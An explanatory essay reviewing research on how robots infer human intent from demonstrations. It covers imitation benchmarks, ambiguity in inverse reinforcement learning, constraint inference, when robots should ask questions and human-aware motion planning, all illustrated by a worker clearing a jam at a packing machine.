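| Act with Intent | What the next 1.6 seconds should achieve, and progress so far | A model's interpretation of robot demonstrations | Why anyone wants the result, and most limits on how to reach it |

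If the teacher model were given video of a robot switching off the packing machine, it might write that the machine has stopped so that the gripper can remove the carton. That answer would satisfy the prompt, which requires an explanation of how a segment advances the instruction but no mention of whom the switch protects.

The scores of the different systems are not comparable. Lee and colleagues report an average of 41.8% for a model called π0 on the four SimplerEnv tasks, while Xie and colleagues report 27.1% for the same model on tasks with the same names. Because the results for this shared baseline differ so much, the gap between 84.7% and 66.1% is weak evidence about which idea of intent is better.

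One result from *Act with Intent* also supports the rival view. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen with 24 tasks, GR00T succeeded 64.1% of the time after training on 100 demonstrations per task, and 70.3% with intent training added. NVIDIA's version of GR00T, trained on 3,000 demonstrations per task without intent training, reached 70.8%. The two versions differ in other ways, but the figures suggest that an explicit intent may reduce the number of demonstrations a policy needs without giving it anything that more data couldn't provide.

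### The Imitator Game

In FLUX-mimic and *Act with Intent*, a person states the task in words. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for robots whose only specification of the task is a video of someone doing it. The policy π(a_t | o_t, V) chooses the next action a_t based on the robot's observation o_t and the video V. The robot has to do the same job in its own scene, which may differ from the one in the video.

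The benchmark has four levels. In the researchers' main example, the person in the video makes tea by steeping a tea bag. The last column of the table applies the same levels to the packing machine.

| Level | What the robot finds | What it has to reproduce | At the packing machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | The same tea bag in the same place | The movement | The same carton, jammed in the same place |
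| L1 | The tea bag in front instead of on the right | The same final state, by another movement | The carton jammed further to the left |
| L2 | Loose tea leaves | The same task, with a different object of the same kind | A carton of another size |
| L3 | No tea, only matcha powder | The same intent, by mixing instead of steeping | No switch, only an emergency-stop cord |

L3 is the only level at which the robot has to use an object in a different way to reach the same end. In another of the paper's examples, the task is to fill a cup, and a water tap replaces the teapot. Nobody tells the robot which level it faces, so it has to judge from the video and its own camera how much of the demonstration still applies.

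Zhou and colleagues collected more than 20,000 episodes for training. Each pairs a clip of a person doing a task with a robot doing the same task. About 11,700 episodes use a real two-armed robot under remote control, and 10,000 use a simulated one. The 53 tasks come from homes, supermarkets, restaurants, warehouses, hospitals and laboratories.

The researchers tested nine models of three types. Four were vision-language-action models: OpenVLA, RDT-1B, GR00T-N1.6 and π0.5. These accept words rather than a demonstration video, so the researchers gave them a detailed written description of the video. Two others, XSkill and UniSkill, learn representations of skills that people and robots share. The last three, ACT, Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT, normally respond only to the robot's own observations, so the researchers added a summary of the human video as an input. They trained three versions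 of each of these last three models, with different image or video encoders, which brought the total to 15 trained variants.

The researchers trained the models on 15, 30 or 45 tasks, then tested them on five of those tasks and five new ones. The models attempted the new tasks both with no further training (*zero-shot*) and after training on ten paired demonstrations (*few-shot*). All 15 variants ran in simulation, but only π0.5, XSkill, ACT and Diffusion Policy ran on the real robot. Ten volunteers judged the real-robot attempts from video without knowing the model or the level, and only a complete success counted.

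| Real robot, average of four models | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the training set | 54% | 55% | 54% | 39% |
| New tasks, zero-shot | 21% | 21% | 17% | 22% |
| New tasks, ten demonstrations | 42% | 42% | 39% | 29% |

The paper's main claim, that performance is stable up to L2 and collapses at L3, rests on the first and third rows. Robots coped with a cup in another place, or with another cup, but did worse with an object they had to use differently.

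Zero-shot success rates were low, and no variant exceeded 13% in simulation. The paper's summary gives this limit for every model, but some exceeded it on the real robot. As the number of training tasks grew from 15 to 45, success there rose from 24% to 33% for XSkill (29% on average), from 22% to 30% for ACT, and from 19% to 25% for Diffusion Policy. π0.5, which received a description instead of the video, stayed at about 4%.

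Ten demonstrations made a large difference, and 12 of the 15 variants did better still if they had first trained on the paired episodes, though three did worse. On new tasks in simulation, this earlier training raised XSkill from 35% to 73% and GR00T from 21% to 67%. It raised π0.5 only from 80% to 85%, so the ten demonstrations were enough for most of that model's performance. On the real robot, XSkill rose from 28% to 49%.

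### Does the drop at L3 show a failure to understand purpose?

If large policies learned goals automatically, they should have handled matcha powder almost as well as loose tea leaves. The drop in performance at L3 is therefore evidence that they don't, at least for these models and this amount of data. It's less clear that the models failed because they hadn't learned the purpose.

The average conceals large differences between models. These are the results on the new tasks after ten demonstrations:

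| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSkill | 53% | 57% | 56% | 29% |
| π0.5 | 44% | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| ACT | 37% | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| Diffusion Policy | 33% | 37% | 29% | 25% |

XSkill's success rate falls by almost half between L2 and L3, which accounts for about two-thirds of the drop in the average. ACT doesn't drop at all. On the tasks from the training set, XSkill falls only from 63% to 57%, while the other three models together fall from about 51% to 33%. The drop appears in both sets of tasks, so it is probably not specific to one model. But which model drops most depends on the tasks, and each set has only five.

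Each task also has only one substitution per level. Zhou and colleagues chose this design so that every level would have the same amount of training data. Five replacement objects therefore determine the whole L3 score for the new tasks. If two of them happen to be heavy or slippery, the score will fall even if the robot has identified the right purpose. The researchers acknowledge that they have not measured how much results vary between substitutions.

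The simulated results show how much the choice of objects can matter. Scores in simulation were lowest at L2, not L3. On tasks from the training set, the average over all the variants was 62%, 57%, 48% and 63% from L0 to L3. The researchers explain that at L2 the simulated robot also had to use its other arm, and that it could often handle the L3 objects much as it had handled the originals. Because the "intent" score depends so heavily on which arm the robot uses, it partly measures something other than intent.

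A deeper problem with treating L3 as a test of inference is that the robots had apparently been shown the substitution before the test. The training data included 50 demonstrations for each task at each level, and the four levels did not have to share one set of ten demonstrations of a new task. From such examples, a policy could learn to stir powder when shown a video of a tea bag, without working out that both make a hot drink. Success at L3 after this training doesn't prove that a robot has understood a purpose, and failure could mean that stirring powder is harder to learn from a few examples.

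The zero-shot test avoids this problem because the robots had no demonstrations of the new tasks at any level. Success rates did not drop at L3. But the models failed about four times out of five even at L0, where the movement in the video would still have worked, so the cause of these failures was not specific to replacing one kind of object with another.

Many of the failures were physical. Grippers closed before they reached the object, a thin spoon slipped, and robots did not lift a mug high enough to hang it on a rack. In one of the new tasks, a robot had to put a remote control in a box. At L3 it sometimes grasped the remote but put it in the wrong place, which could well be a mistake about the goal. It also sometimes released the remote too early, which looks more like poor control.

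The written descriptions state the task's underlying intent, the layout of the objects and the steps for each arm, and a person checked them. π0.5 therefore didn't have to infer the purpose from the video. It still succeeded only 28% of the time at L3 after ten demonstrations, and almost never in the zero-shot test on the real robot. Telling a robot the purpose is evidently not enough if it can't turn that purpose into movement. The descriptions may also have hurt π0.5's performance, since they include steps that no longer apply at L3. Replacing them with text written entirely by people made almost no difference on familiar tasks, but the researchers did not try shorter descriptions or ones that gave only the purpose.

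The demonstrations did influence which task the robot performed. When the researchers replaced the video with one of an unrelated task, ACT's success on familiar simulated tasks fell from 81% to 30%, and Diffusion Policy's fell from 67% to zero. ACT still succeeded sometimes, presumably because it could infer the task from the objects on the table. But a robot could get these results by using the video to choose among tasks it already knew, which is much simpler than working out what a stranger wants.

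ACT and Diffusion Policy also received very little of the video, only four frames from each clip, reduced to 256 numbers. Four frames may be enough to recognise tea-making but would easily miss the moment when the worker at the packing machine turns the switch. The researchers also left the large pretrained networks unchanged and trained only the parts that produce actions. They report that training more of the network in early trials gave similar gains for the different types of model, but they didn't run the full comparison.

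For these reasons, the benchmark doesn't test the rival view in its strongest form. That view is about policies whose backbones have learned from enormous amounts of video, and none of the nine models was a video-action model like FLUX-mimic. Zhou and colleagues conclude that more data or larger action decoders alone are unlikely to produce imitation of intent. Their own figures are less discouraging. On new tasks with ten demonstrations, success on the real robot rose from 23% to 36% at L3 and from 34% to 48% at L0 as the number of training tasks went from 15 to 45. The gap didn't close, but L3 was still improving about as fast as L0, and 45 tasks is far fewer than a person has seen.

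A better test would use several unfamiliar substitutions for each task, after checking that the robot could handle the new objects when told exactly what to do. It would then compare robots that received only the video with robots that also received a sentence about the purpose. If the sentence helped, the robots with only the video had probably missed the purpose. If large video-action models did equally well without the sentence, the case for explicit goals would be much weaker. *Act with Intent* makes part of this comparison, and the explicit representation helped, but its robots always had an instruction as well.

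The benchmark also has no L3 version for six of the 53 tasks. For two, such as tearing open packaging to take out a sample, the researchers considered a substitution ill-defined. The other four involve hazards: pouring liquid medicine, stirring a beaker, pouring a chemical reagent and opening a container in a laboratory. Leaving these out is sensible because improvising with them could be dangerous, but it also removes the cases in which the right response to a missing object is to stop. A robot that had learned why people pour reagents from a particular vessel would reject some substitutes. In the remaining tasks, the volunteers would presumably have counted stopping as a failure.

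## When does a robot infer the wrong purpose?

A robot can infer the wrong purpose from a person's actions. The worker's behaviour may fit several purposes equally well, or the robot may have a wrong model of how she makes choices. The robot may also leave out a precaution she takes because it seems to add nothing to the job. At the packing machine, leaving out a precaution is the most dangerous of these errors, and the other two help explain why it is hard to prevent.

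### Every action fits many goals

In Ng and Russell's method, a reward function explains the worker's behaviour if each of her actions leads to at least as much expected reward as any alternative. A reward function that gives zero points to everything always passes this test, because all actions then lead to the same reward. It describes a worker who doesn't care what happens, and the robot can't rule it out however long it watches her.

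Engineers can easily exclude that answer, but other ambiguities are harder to notice. Suppose the worker always tugs the carton out, which crushes one carton in five. A slow pull would crush none but would take ten seconds longer, at a cost of ten points. Two reward functions explain her choice equally well:

| Reward function | Her tug (crushes 20%) | Robot's tug (crushes 50%) | Slow pull | What the robot would do |
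|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 30 points for each crushed carton | −6 | −15 | −10 | Pull slowly |
| Lose 6 points for each tug, whatever happens to the carton | −6 | −6 | −10 | Tug |

When she does the task, the two purposes always predict the same behaviour. The difference shows only when a robot with a rougher grip takes over, and a robot that had learned the second purpose would crush half the cartons.

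In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that the problem is general. Under the standard models of how people choose, a reward learned where actions have one set of consequences may lead to the wrong actions where the consequences differ. This is a problem for purposive learning because many actions have different consequences when a robot with a different body performs them. Skalse and Abate add that the problem can disappear if engineers narrow down the possible reward functions in advance. For example, telling the software that only the carton's final condition matters would eliminate the second row of the table, but the engineers would have to know this before the robot learned anything.

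The robot could also watch her under many different conditions, for example with a clumsier tool. If she always made the best choice, this would let the robot tell the two reward functions apart. But people often don't make the best choice, and then even unlimited observation may not be enough to distinguish them.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy:

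p(R) = π

The robot observes only π. For any reward function at all, some planner would turn it into the behaviour the robot saw. Here are four explanations of why the worker switches off the machine before reaching in:

| What she wants | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| To clear the jam and keep her hands | She usually chooses well |
| Nothing | She follows the same routine whatever she wants |
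| To perform exactly these actions | She takes whichever action is most rewarding at that moment |
| To leave the carton stuck and injure herself | She does the opposite of what would achieve it |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour. Researchers would normally choose the simplest, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a robot could do the same. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

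Any program that explains her behaviour must contain enough information to generate it. The second and third explanations contain very little else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The first is longer because it also has to describe how, when and by how much her judgement goes wrong. The fourth is the first with a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner, so it is almost the same length. A robot that favours short explanations would therefore tend to choose the second or third, which are absurd. It would also have no reason to prefer her real goal to its opposite.

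Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the minimum length, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the realistic explanation is much longer. One of their arguments is that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that a realistic explanation contains choices the behaviour doesn't determine.

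People do infer each other's goals, though, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour, and they hope that a few such assumptions would let a robot learn the rest from data. This seems realistic for a packing machine. An engineer who specifies that workers don't want to injure themselves has already ruled out the fourth explanation. The proof shows that robots need assumptions that observed behaviour can't supply, which is a much weaker conclusion than that robots can't learn goals.

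*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that what a robot can infer from a person who is still learning a task depends on how it assumes she makes choices. If the robot assumes only that her choices improve enough over time, it can learn which action she prefers in each situation, but nothing general about how she ranks the others. If it assumes that she is noisy-rational, it can put a limit on the error in the whole reward function, because the frequency of each mistake then shows how bad it is. The robot gets this information only if people actually make mistakes in that way.

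### The wrong model of the person

Skalse and Abate work out how wrong a model of the person can be before the robot learns the wrong reward. A robot that assumes people always act optimally has no margin for error. A robot that uses the noisy-rational model still learns which actions are best, as long as the person chooses the best action more often than any other in each situation. But it can correctly rank all the possible ways of doing the job only if the person fits the model in every respect except possibly the value of β.

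The condition that people usually choose the best action can easily fail in a workplace. If most workers reach into the machine with the power on because they haven't been hurt so far, the robot will infer that leaving the power on is best.

A robot using any of the standard models can infer the wrong purpose if it makes a wrong assumption about how much people care about the future. Suppose a quick fix is worth 5 points to a worker and a thorough repair is worth 8, but the repair's benefit comes three steps later. If each step of delay takes 20% off a reward's value for her, the repair is worth only 8 × 0.8³, or about 4.1 points now, so she chooses the quick fix. A robot that assumes 5% per step would infer that she values the thorough repair at no more than 5/0.95³, or about 5.8 points. Choosing a better percentage may not solve this, because most models assume that value falls by the same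 proportion at every step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that researchers think hyperbolic discounting, in which value drops steeply at first and then more slowly, describes people better.

These results use a strict standard, under which a learned reward is wrong unless it has exactly the same best actions, or the same full ranking, as the real one. Skalse and Abate expect small errors in the assumptions to do less damage, but they don't analyse this. Hong and Bhatia (2022) do so in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, and show that a tiny bias can cause an arbitrarily large error in the reward if someone designs the bias for that purpose. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model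 of the person, so better models of people should lead to better inferences.

A wrong model of a person's irrationality can hurt a robot's inferences more than the irrationality itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested robots in simulation on people with various biases. A bias sometimes helped the robot infer the reward if the robot knew which bias the person had, but its inferences got much worse when it treated everyone as noisy-rational. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because she can't see far enough ahead to notice a more distant one. The robot assumes she compared the two, so it concludes that the distant one can't be much better.

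A robot can try to avoid inferring the wrong purpose by learning each person's biases along with her goals, but it has to do more than watch her. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that a biased person in one environment can look identical to an unbiased person in an environment where the rewards are on a different scale. To tell them apart, the robot has to change something about the situation and see how the person responds.

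### Mistaking ordinary work for a lesson

A robot becomes overconfident if it wrongly assumes that the person is teaching, as in the storage-bay example. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to treat ordinary work as a lesson or to treat a lesson as ordinary work.

Mistaking ordinary work for teaching is provably never better than mistaking teaching for ordinary work. Suppose a robot correctly interprets a person's ordinary work. If she begins to teach and the robot still treats her behaviour as ordinary work, the result can only stay the same or improve, because she adapts her behaviour to help that robot. If instead the robot begins to treat her ordinary work as teaching, the result can only stay the same or get worse, because its earlier interpretation was already the best one for her.

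To test this on people, Milli and Dragan reused data from 60 online participants who moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Each of the three colours was either safe or lost the participant two points per step. Some participants earned points only for their own route. The researchers told the others that another person would learn from their route and that they would also earn that person's points. Software then inferred which colours were safe.

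As expected, the software did worst when it treated ordinary routes as lessons. But the software that assumed nobody was teaching also did slightly better with the participants who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. Labelling certain recordings as lessons, as an employer might, is therefore not enough to justify the stronger conclusions. People don't teach the way the teaching model predicts. That model was the better description of only 70% of the participants who were trying to teach, while the ordinary model was the better description of 90% of the rest.

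Milli and Dragan then gave the robot a model that predicted the teachers' behaviour much more accurately, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They explain how a model can be better at prediction and worse at inference. If a model underestimates how often people take an action that makes sense for only one goal, its predictions are less accurate, but the robot can still infer the goal when it sees that action. Errors in the model can only mislead the robot about actions that fit several goals. An engineer who chose the model that best predicts workers' movements could therefore choose one that is worse at inferring their goals.

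The safer default is for the robot to assume that people are just doing their jobs, although it will then learn more slowly from a good teacher than it could.

### A precaution that looks unnecessary

Now suppose the robot has a reasonable model of the worker and has correctly learned that she wants the carton out. Several of the methods described so far would still leave out switching off the machine, because that step neither moves the carton nor is visible in the final scene.

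A precaution is hard to recognise because nothing happens when it works. Suppose people switch off a machine before clearing a jam because, with the power on, the mechanism moves unexpectedly in one jam out of a thousand. A robot that left the power on in 50 trial runs would have a 95% chance of seeing no such movement, and switching off the machine would then seem to be a waste of time.

Methods that remove wasted effort make a robot more likely to infer the wrong purpose. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes a robot that learns from competent people whose controls force them to take roundabout routes. The robot looks for a faster way to reach the goal. This is sensible when a joystick can't move an arm diagonally, but a worker's detour to the switch would look much the same to the robot.

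Children often make the opposite mistake and copy plainly useless steps, as in Horner and Whiten's transparent-box experiment (2005). Psychologists call this *over-imitation*. Lyons, Young and Keil proposed in 2007 that children who watch an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object mistake the useless steps for necessary ones.

Children probably have other reasons for copying useless steps besides mistaking them for necessary ones. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 children aged five to eight with familiar objects, so that the useless step was easy to spot. The children still copied it, and older children did so more than younger ones. The older children also copied more after watching a live person than after watching a video, which suggests that they had social reasons. Whiten, Allan and colleagues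 (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put a puzzle box in Edinburgh Zoo and had an actor posing as a visitor take a reward out of it, using some steps that did nothing. Most of the children and adults who watched copied every useless step, although nobody had asked them to and they didn't know they were in an experiment.

Over-imitation wastes effort, but *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* summarises a theory that copying everything lets people acquire practices whose reasons they can't see. This can help with safety procedures, which are often such practices. A new employee who switches off the machine because everyone else does is protected before she understands why it's necessary.

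### When should a robot copy a step it doesn't understand?

The answer depends on how the cost of a needless step compares with the cost of omitting a necessary one. Suppose that switching off the machine takes 20 seconds, at one point per second. If the step is a real precaution, skipping it causes an injury in one jam out of a thousand, and engineers give an injury a penalty of a million points. Skipping it then costs an average of 1,000 points per jam. The robot should keep the step if

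P(precaution) × 1,000 > 20

or whenever the probability that it is a precaution exceeds 2%. A robot that was 95% sure the switch was irrelevant should still use it. The same calculation lets the robot stop moving the box when the way is clear, if the worst consequence of leaving the box alone is a few lost seconds.

Faithful copying is the better default when a step takes little time or effort and skipping it could hurt someone. The robot should copy the step and its place in the sequence, not the exact movement of the worker's hand.

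But copying protects people only in situations like the one in the demonstration, so it won't help at a machine with a second switch. A copied step can also be dangerous in a new setting, for example if the switch there also powers a fan that removes fumes. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that imitation reproduces only the behaviour in the training data and doesn't enforce safety. If the worker skipped the switch on the day of the recording, a robot that copied the worker faithfully would skip it too.

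Psychological research also suggests that "copy what people would copy" is an unreliable rule. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* reports less over-imitation when people performed the useless step with a different tool from the useful one. The worker uses a switch for one step and her hands for the next. A robot that took a change of tools as a sign that a step was irrelevant would be more likely to skip the switch.

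### Learning the limits as well as the goal

A robot could try to learn forbidden actions directly. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) assume the robot already knows the reward and infer *constraints*, the situations or actions that people must avoid. If a person consistently passes up an easier way to do the job, the method infers that the easier way is forbidden.

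They adapt the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues, in which the probability of a path ξ depends on its reward R(ξ). If no demonstration breaks the constraints C, the probability of N demonstrations is

P(demonstrations | C) = Π exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)^N

The product runs over the demonstrated paths. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R(ξ)) over every path that C still allows. The numerator doesn't depend on C, so the method can make the demonstrations more probable only by reducing Z(C). It therefore bans whatever people would have been most likely to do but never did.

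Suppose there are only two ways to clear the jam. Reaching in with the power on takes one point of effort, and switching off first takes three. Without a constraint, we would expect the worker to switch off first only 12% of the time, and the chance that she would do so five times in a row is about one in 40,000. If reaching in with the power on is forbidden, that chance is 100%. When the robot's model allows for such a constraint, the extra effort that made switching off look wasteful becomes evidence that it matters.

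Banning everything the worker didn't do would fit the recordings even better, but then the robot couldn't do anything new. To avoid this, the software adds one simple constraint at a time and stops when the next one would barely improve the fit.

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on recordings of 16 volunteers who walked across a room around an obstacle. The software had learned how people cross the empty room, and nobody told it about the obstacle. It correctly inferred that something blocked the middle of the floor, but it also wrongly marked three places as forbidden. A stricter stopping rule would reduce such false alarms, but the software could then miss real constraints.

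The method has four weaknesses that matter at the packing machine:

- It can learn a rule only if obeying it costs something. In a simulated test, it failed to detect a ban on a diagonal movement that nobody would have wanted to make anyway.
- Every demonstration must obey the rule. If one tired worker reaches in with the power on, the software can no longer infer that this is forbidden.
- The software's description of a situation has to include whether the power is on. Otherwise "switch off before reaching in" is a rule about the order of events, which Scobee and Sastry leave to future work.
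- The robot has to know the reward already. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of reward and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. The worker might switch off the machine because she dislikes the noise.

Later methods have removed other limits. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) describe two lines of research in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. One uses the mathematics of optimal choice and needs few demonstrations, but engineers usually have to supply equations for how the system moves and the general form of the constraint. The other builds on Scobee and Sastry's work and uses neural networks, which can represent complicated constraints, but the robot usually has to explore and may break the rules while it learns them. This makes exploration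 unsuitable for learning rules such as not reaching into a live machine.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two. Their software learns from safe demonstrations how actions change the situation. It then generates slightly different behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treats this as probably forbidden because the expert didn't do it. They report that in simulation this method infers constraints better and leads to safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed recordings. Their main setting still assumes that the reward is known and that experts never break the rules.

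A robot can need many demonstrations when nobody chooses them for what they would reveal. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) addresses this problem and tests its method in simulation and on a real robot arm with seven joints.

A robot can also get constraints from general knowledge instead of from the worker. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) gives the example of handling liquid near electronic devices, where the instruction may not mention the danger. The system keeps an explicit collection of safety constraints, selects the ones that apply to a task before it plans, and adds new ones it identifies. This could supply the rule about live machinery even if every worker in the recordings had ignored it. But the software has to recognise that the rule applies, and it may lack information about a particular machine's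 hazards.

### Keeping more than one explanation

The 2% calculation works only if the robot still considers it possible that the switch is a precaution. A robot that picks the most likely explanation and discards the rest would set that probability to zero. Keeping several explanations, each with its own probability, lets an unlikely but serious one affect what the robot does.

This takes more computation, since the robot has to work out the consequences of its actions under each explanation. It can also make the robot too cautious to be useful, because almost any action looks dangerous under some explanation. The correct explanation still has to be on the list, and the approach doesn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. If a robot gives equal weight to a reward function and its exact opposite, the two cancel out, and every action has an expected reward of zero.

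### Asking the worker

The robot could also ask, "Why did you switch the machine off?" The answer might reveal in seconds a purpose that ten recordings had left unclear. But questions interrupt people, so researchers have looked for rules about when to ask.

In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot calculates the entropy, or uncertainty, of its probabilities over the person's goals. If the entropy exceeds the penalty for interrupting, the robot asks the question whose answer it expects to reduce the entropy most. A robot that considers two goals equally likely has an entropy of 1 bit, while a robot that is 90% sure of one of the two has 0.47 bits. If the penalty is 0.6, only the first robot asks.

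This rule works well for deciding what someone wants to cook, but it ignores the consequences of being wrong. The robot would interrupt the worker to ask which of two identical bins she prefers, but it would not ask about the switch if it were 90% sure that the switch didn't matter. In the earlier example, the remaining 10% chance of missing a precaution would lose an average of 100 points per jam. A robot near dangerous machinery should weigh the burden of asking against the harm the answer could prevent.

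The number of questions a robot can ask is also limited. *PACT* (2026), which studies robots that help people with a series of tasks, sets a daily limit on questions in some of its tests. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) points out that a robot can read a person's intentions from her movements without interrupting her. This saves time but leaves the ambiguity that the question was meant to resolve.

The robot also has to ask the right question. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), models asked people for help explaining why a robot had failed. The two main models never asked the open question "what went wrong?", even just after saying they couldn't determine the cause. They mostly asked people to confirm a cause they already favoured, and at most 14% of their questions concerned the cause they were least sure about. A robot like this might ask the worker whether loose tape had jammed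 the carton, without asking about the switch.

In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) warn that questions that are hard to answer can lead to wrong or uncertain answers and more questions. Their robot therefore considers both how easily a person can answer a question and how much the answer would help. It identifies objects by features such as colour and shape, which are much easier to describe than the reason for a habit.

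The worker may not know the reason either. She may switch off the machine because someone taught her to, and the robot could mistake an honest "I always do that" for permission to skip the step. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. It may help for the robot to ask about the exact change it is considering, such as "If I do this with a steel gripper, does the machine still have to be off?" The worker can answer that even if she has never thought about why she uses the switch. If she isn't sure, the robot should leave the machine off until someone who knows the mechanism says otherwise.

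## Does predicting what a worker will do next make shared work safer?

Once the robot has learned the job, it may have to work next to the person who taught it. It might be stacking cartons an arm's length away while the worker clears a jam. If it predicts that she is about to turn toward the waste bin, it can move its arm out of her way before she turns. But if it wrongly predicts that she will stay where she is, its arm may be too close to stop in time.

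### Better help or fewer injuries?

In the TUM interview, Cheng said that a robot that understands people can assist them "much more effectively". He presented this as an idea for future research, cited no trial, and did not mention injuries.

In *Quest for Meaning*, a 2019 article for the engineering website Wevolver, Alvarez Trentini went further and claimed that robots must understand the meaning of people's activities to work alongside them "safely and effectively". But the evidence in the article is about effectiveness. It describes the iCub's recognition tests and C-LEARN, an MIT system that learns a task from general information about handling objects plus a single demonstration. C-LEARN could not yet avoid collisions. According to the article, some robots can already work without a fence because they are lighter than traditional industrial robots and have sensors and cameras that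 help them share a workspace. None of these features requires a robot to understand anyone's purpose.

Better help can even make an injury more likely. Suppose the worker pulls out the carton and the robot predicts that she has finished. Restarting the machine immediately would save a few seconds on most jams, but she could lose a hand if she reaches back in for a scrap of cardboard. Waiting for her to step away would be slower but safer.

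### From a predicted goal to a path

Inverse planning gives the robot a probability for each of the worker's possible goals, but to avoid her, the robot needs to know where she might be at each moment. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) shows how to use the probabilities of a person's goals to predict where they might be, using the example of a small drone flying through a room while a person walks around.

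The software starts from the person's current position and uses the noisy-rational model to work out how likely she is to take each possible step. It then repeats the calculation from every place she might have reached:

P(x′ at time τ + 1) = Σ P(x at time τ) × P(a | x)

The sum runs over every position x and action a that would bring her to x′. The result is a map for each future moment, showing the probability that she will be at each point on the floor.

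Next, the software checks possible flight paths against these maps. For each moment it marks the area H(τ) in which she would be too close to the drone, and enlarges it to allow for the furthest the drone could drift from its planned path. The risk of the whole path is approximately

P(collision) ≈ max over τ of P(she is in H(τ))

The planner rejects any point where the probability of a collision exceeds a threshold, which Fisac and colleagues set at 1%. It then picks the most efficient remaining path, and plans again when the worker moves.

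Suppose the robot at the packing machine has to carry some cartons across the route to bin B. The worker seems to be heading for bin A, but if she is going to B, the robot will be in her way. In the earlier two-bins example with β = 1, the probability of B is still 1.8% after two steps toward A but only 0.2% after three, so the robot can cross after the third. With β = 0.25, it would have to wait for ten. If an engineer sets β too high, the robot will appear more efficient because it waits for fewer steps, but it will be more likely to collide with her.

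The formula also uses only the riskiest moment on the path, so the risk over the whole path can be higher than 1%. If ten moments each carried an independent risk of 1%, the total would be 9.6%. Fisac and colleagues regard independence as unrealistic, since a person's position depends on where she was a moment ago. They accept that their approximation is optimistic and rely on the robot to correct its path as new predictions arrive.

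A robot that shares a workbench with a person has to predict how the whole arm will move, whereas a walking person can be treated as a point on a map. Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2015) recorded two people doing an assembly task together and used the recordings to learn a cost function that explained how they moved. Their software then predicted a reach by planning it for a model of the human body with 23 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), and replanned as the other person moved. It predicted better than the baseline methods and also worked on similar tasks. This is evidence that the approach can predict reaching, but two people are a very small sample, and better predictions don't necessarily lead to fewer injuries.

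### What happened when people worked with such robots?

Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested the effect on people directly. Their participants did a shared task with two versions of a robot. One planned its movements around the person, and the other always took the shortest path. These are the results for the adaptive robot compared with the other one:

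| Measure | Difference with the adaptive robot |
|---|---|
| Time to complete the task | 5.57% faster |
| Person and robot moving at the same time | 19.9% more |
| Time the person spent idle | 2.96% less |
| Time the robot spent idle | 17.3% less |
| Distance between person and robot | 15.1% greater |

In questionnaires, participants also reported feeling safer and more comfortable with the adaptive robot and more satisfied with it as a teammate. The task went faster even though the robot stayed further away from people. This supports Cheng's claim that robots that understand what people are doing can help more effectively, at least if adapting to someone's movements counts as understanding. The experiment compared two ways of planning a movement, so it doesn't show whether knowing the person's purpose would have added anything.

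The evidence on injury is much weaker. Lasota and Shah measured distance and how safe people felt, not harm. People who feel safer could even be in more danger, since someone who trusts a robot may stand closer to it. An average distance can also hide dangerous moments. Suppose one robot always stays 0.9 m from the worker, while another stays 1.2 m away for nine minutes out of ten and 0.3 m away in the tenth. The second robot is more likely to hit her, even though its average distance is 23% greater.

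Researchers have good reason to rely on such proxies, because injuries are likely to be too rare to measure in small trials. *Benefits of Multi-Objective Trajectory Adaptation in Close-Proximity Human-Robot Interaction* (Chuy, Sapra and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of planning a robot's movements: maximising its distance from the user, maximising task performance, and balancing several objectives. Each of the 18 participants experienced all three. If such robots injured someone once in every 100,000 hours of shared work, and each participant spent an hour with one, the chance of seeing an injury during the trial would be about 0.02%. If the robot were ten times as dangerous, the chance would still be only about 0.2%, so a trial of this size could not detect the difference.

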